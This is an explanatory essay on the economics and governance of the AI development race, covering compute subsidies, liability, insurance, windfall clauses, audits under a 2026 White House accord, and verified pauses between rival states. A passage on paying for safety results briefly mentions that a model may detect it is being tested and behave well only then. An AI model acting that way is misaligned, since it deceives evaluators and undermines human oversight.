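Governments can influence the price of computing power through taxes and subsidies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance makes a developer likelier to win, but a more powerful system may also be harder to make safe. Leaving out constants, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are:

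odds = S^α ÷ P^(βθ)

S and P are the computing power spent on safety and performance. α and β measure how quickly that spending improves each, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

Cheaper computing power lets developers buy more of it for both safety and performance. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that developers double their spending on each. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16%, so a higher price would make AI safer. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19%, so a higher price would make AI more dangerous. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive computing power increases safety only when θ is greater than α/β. They also note that researchers know much less about how safety improves with computing power than about how performance does, so it is hard to say which case applies.

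A small subsidy to one developer often makes AI less safe, for the same reason that a general price cut can. A very large one makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. That result assumes that the recipient wants stronger AI only to win. It also applies poorly to a contest between states, since a rival government could subsidise its own developers in response.

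Choosing the right recipient is difficult too. If safety becomes much harder as performance improves, a subsidy that helps a weaker developer catch up makes both developers cut corners on safety. Subsidising the stronger one is better for safety, but when the difficulty rises most steeply, it is best to subsidise nobody. Subsidising the developer that fears a disaster more can also be worse than subsidising its less careful rival, because the rival cuts corners to keep up and the careful developer may not be able to compensate. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them.

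### Paying for results and setting conditions on purchases

Developers can use subsidized computing power to move faster. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a certain level of safety in return for a discount. A government could go further and pay only for safety results that an independent body has checked. Donors did something similar for vaccines in 2009, when five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that supplied suitable pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries.

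Paying for safety results works only if the buyer can recognise them. Doctors can count infections, but a model that behaves well in a test may have detected that it was being tested. Payments would probably go mostly to work that is easy to check, such as defences against prompt injection, which customers already have a reason to buy. Rewards for finding hidden faults in other developers' models might achieve more, because a demonstrated fault is much easier to check than a claim that a model has none.

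Cheaper safety research may not end a race either. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger rises steadily as capability gets further ahead of safety. Racing can then remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as capability does at full speed.

A government can also refuse to buy models that haven't passed certain tests, which reduces the reward for winning with an unsafe model. The condition applies to every bidder, so a company that takes the time to meet it won't lose the contract to one that doesn't. But governments buy far less than commercial customers do, so the condition would probably affect only a small part of what companies stand to earn. A government that believes it is in a race may also drop its own conditions, and the Department of War already has a board that can waive many of them.

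### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people, so it acts directly on the hazard externality. In Gan's model of three racing companies, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33% if each company counts all the harm its own research might do. In practice, liability would achieve less, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $60 billion does $600 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of it.

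Trout judged in 2025 that several AI start-ups could not have paid an unexpected claim of $20 billion, although the largest listed technology companies could. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money, and both have grown a great deal since. Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, because both expect the prize to be worth far more.

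Insurance could help if the insurer had a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe. The insurer could charge riskier developers more, inspect their work, refuse to cover some of them and pay for safety research. But an insured developer has less to lose from an accident and so may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance would reduce the overall risk only if the insurer's efforts outweighed this effect.

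Trout therefore proposes legally requiring only a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the insured companies, would provide the cover. Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Members of a mutual would share the cost of each other's disasters, so they would have some reason to watch one another.

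Liability and insurance don't work well for a disaster so large that no defendant or insurer could pay the victims. They also work poorly between states, because a country has little chance of collecting damages from a rival government.

### Sharing gains and findings

Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits they make from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, or how much teams mind a rival winning. Giving away some of the prize reduces the difference between winning and losing, and so reduces enmity:

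new enmity = old enmity × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)

Here τ is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away, and d is how much the developers dislike giving it away. d is 0 if they value donating the money as much as keeping it, and 1 if they consider the donation as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and d is 0.2. Without a clause, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the winner must give away half the prize, enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety rises to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to 0.65, because its better chance of surviving to enjoy the prize outweighs the prize's smaller size. A pledge to give away about 65% would make the leader completely safe and raise its expected payoff to 0.87.

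Bova and colleagues find that developers have more reason to join such a clause when the race is more dangerous. They also find that developers who join before anyone knows who is ahead would usually still want the clause after finding out. The main exception is a leader so far ahead that it would have been completely or almost completely safe anyway, because it would give up part of the prize for little or no extra safety.

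The clause's greatest weakness is enforcement. It takes effect only if every competitor signs it, and the winner might become powerful enough to ignore it. This is an even bigger problem for states, which compete partly for power. A government can promise to share profits, but it is hard to see how it would share a military advantage.

Publishing research could also remove the reward for arriving first. In Gan's model, if every company publishes its capability findings immediately, no company can get ahead, so hurrying does not help it win. Publication also removes the hazard externality. With three companies, one that keeps its findings private gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only a third of the danger it adds. If all three share their findings, each company's research brings its own arrival forward by only a third as much, so it has no more reason to hurry than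 the three would have together, and they slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

That result depends on complete and immediate publication. A company that delayed or hid its findings would regain some of the advantage of being first. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings too. It covers loss of control over AI but not deliberate misuse, which could become easier if more people knew how to build powerful AI. Casper and Mindermann count powerful AI models that anyone can download among the harder problems in AI safety, because users can remove their safeguards relatively easily.

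### Audits under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows what audits might achieve without a limit on speed. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it calls for each company to set up internal controls that track its models' capabilities and alignment, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company's safety team makes sure that the controls work, and an outside auditor and a board committee provide further checks.

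The companies agreed to set up their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Its text says that turning the steps into law later may make sense.

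Gan finds that the Accord would not slow the race. An audit does not change how much a company gains by arriving a month earlier, or how much of the added danger falls on others, so companies in the model still use half of their computing power for capability research. Making the Accord's protections compulsory would not slow the race either, because each company could still choose its speed.

Audits could still lower risk by leading companies to do more or better safety work. Suppose audits doubled how much safety researchers learned each month. If the companies kept to their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 32%. But they would respond by racing faster, as they would with a larger safety share, and the chance would end up at 44%. That would still be a large improvement, though a doubling is a lot to expect from audits.

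The model also leaves out what happens when an auditor finds that an AI system is dangerous. An audit could slow development if a bad result led the company to stop training, but the terms Gan describes don't require that.

### One company's restraint

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three companies slows down alone. Without restraint, all three use 50% of their computing power for capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

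| Research share of the company that holds back | Research share of its two rivals | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three hold back equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down a little because one competitor has almost left the race. But one company's restraint achieves less than a third of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. Slight restraint can even make the rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving company keeps.

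Anthropic is trying something like this. On 30 November 2026 its head, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

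In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Such a small effect is plausible because other companies are still training models and Anthropic can use some of the time for smaller experiments. Delaying may still be worthwhile if the extra six weeks of work makes the next model safer, or if the delay encourages other companies to do the same.

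### Rival plans for pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei first called for the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to pace AI development.

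The companies disagree about what to limit. In the November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

OpenAI's leaders proposed instead that companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what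 makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay under the limit while improving its model in ways the measure does not detect.

Other critics object to pacing itself. Axios (December 2026) reports in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. The concern is reasonable because a start-up may find it harder than Anthropic to pay for evaluators and wait three months. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would reduce the problem, though the leading companies could still try to influence the rule.

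Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026).

Companies may also need a law because antitrust rules limit what they can agree to among themselves. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to limit research would probably raise more of them.

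### Safety research shared between rival states

Rival countries can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down. Casper and Mindermann argue that countries can often share safety research at "little to no competitive cost", at least where it does not reveal sensitive intellectual property. Their report came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading American and Chinese AI companies, all in a personal capacity. Casper and Mindermann also warn that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so developers need stronger incentives to use those methods.

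Sharing safety research helps much more when countries have time to do that research before dangerous models arrive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. If both race until each has reached the most advanced AI in the model, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 99%. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance falls only to 94%. If the leader also pauses for a year to do safety research, the same sharing lowers the chance from 94% to 47%.

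In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The incident channel could help each side learn from the other's accidents, but it does not limit how fast either develops AI.

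### Why a verified pause becomes harder to maintain

Gan also asks how long two rival countries could maintain a pause in capability research. Each would have to be able to discover a secret advance by the other and restart its own programme before being overtaken. At first this is easier than the gap between them suggests, because a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower initially makes about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

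The time available shrinks as the pause continues. Both countries keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models would not have changed.

Gan uses invented payoffs to show how this could end an agreement. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does, the race resumes and the cheating country gets 1.0. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. When the catch-up time is shorter, reaching that chance requires more intensive monitoring, which costs money.

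| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of the pause to each country, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. The five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project would therefore need much better terms. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until at least month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to one. If restarting took two months, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. If the agreement also included a verified commitment by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, it could last 25.5 months, because the pause would be safer and so more valuable.

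Pauses are harder to maintain when both countries have equal computing power. A follower that was six months behind and relied entirely on its own research could then catch up in 4.4 months. With equal computing power and Gan's original monitoring cost, the two countries could not begin a pause. Cheaper ways to count chips and inspect data centres would therefore matter even more as China's computing power approached America's.

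The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself, although the leader in the model would still reach the most advanced AI first. The 32% figure is only enough to make cheating unprofitable. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a cautious rival would probably want much better monitoring.

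A threat to restart also has to be believable. If a race were as dangerous as Gan's main scenario suggests, a country that caught its rival cheating might prefer to stay paused, and the rival would know this. In that case the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly.

### Does restraint hand the lead to a less careful rival?

The most common objection to slowing down is that a less careful rival will take the lead. It has some support in Gan's model. The common rule that is best for American companies when there is no foreign rival would let the follower overtake them after about 13.6 months. Some domestic rules also make the world less safe when the other country keeps racing:

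| Leader's policy while the follower races | Chance of a catastrophe somewhere |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
| Slowing down whenever the monthly danger reaches a limit | 97% |
| Doing research with a model from some months earlier | 87% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% |
| A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research | 29% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced AI. The two rules that increase the danger slow the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days resembles the second rule, so its effect could depend on whether China accepted a similar one. An early pause gives researchers time while the models are less dangerous and the leader is still far enough ahead to stop.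 But a 12-month pause uses up that entire lead, and if the follower's development remains dangerous after the leader finishes, the chance of catastrophe is 94%.

The objection also assumes that the rival will race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it to start by racing. They add that the United States might lose such a race, that fear of a decisive Chinese or American lead could cause a war, and that either country could lose control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible.

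A country that doubts its rival's intentions can still make restraint less risky by protecting its research. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the longest safe pause from 12 months to about 15. The follower's slower progress and the longer pause together lower the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 18%, again assuming that the danger ends when the first country finishes.
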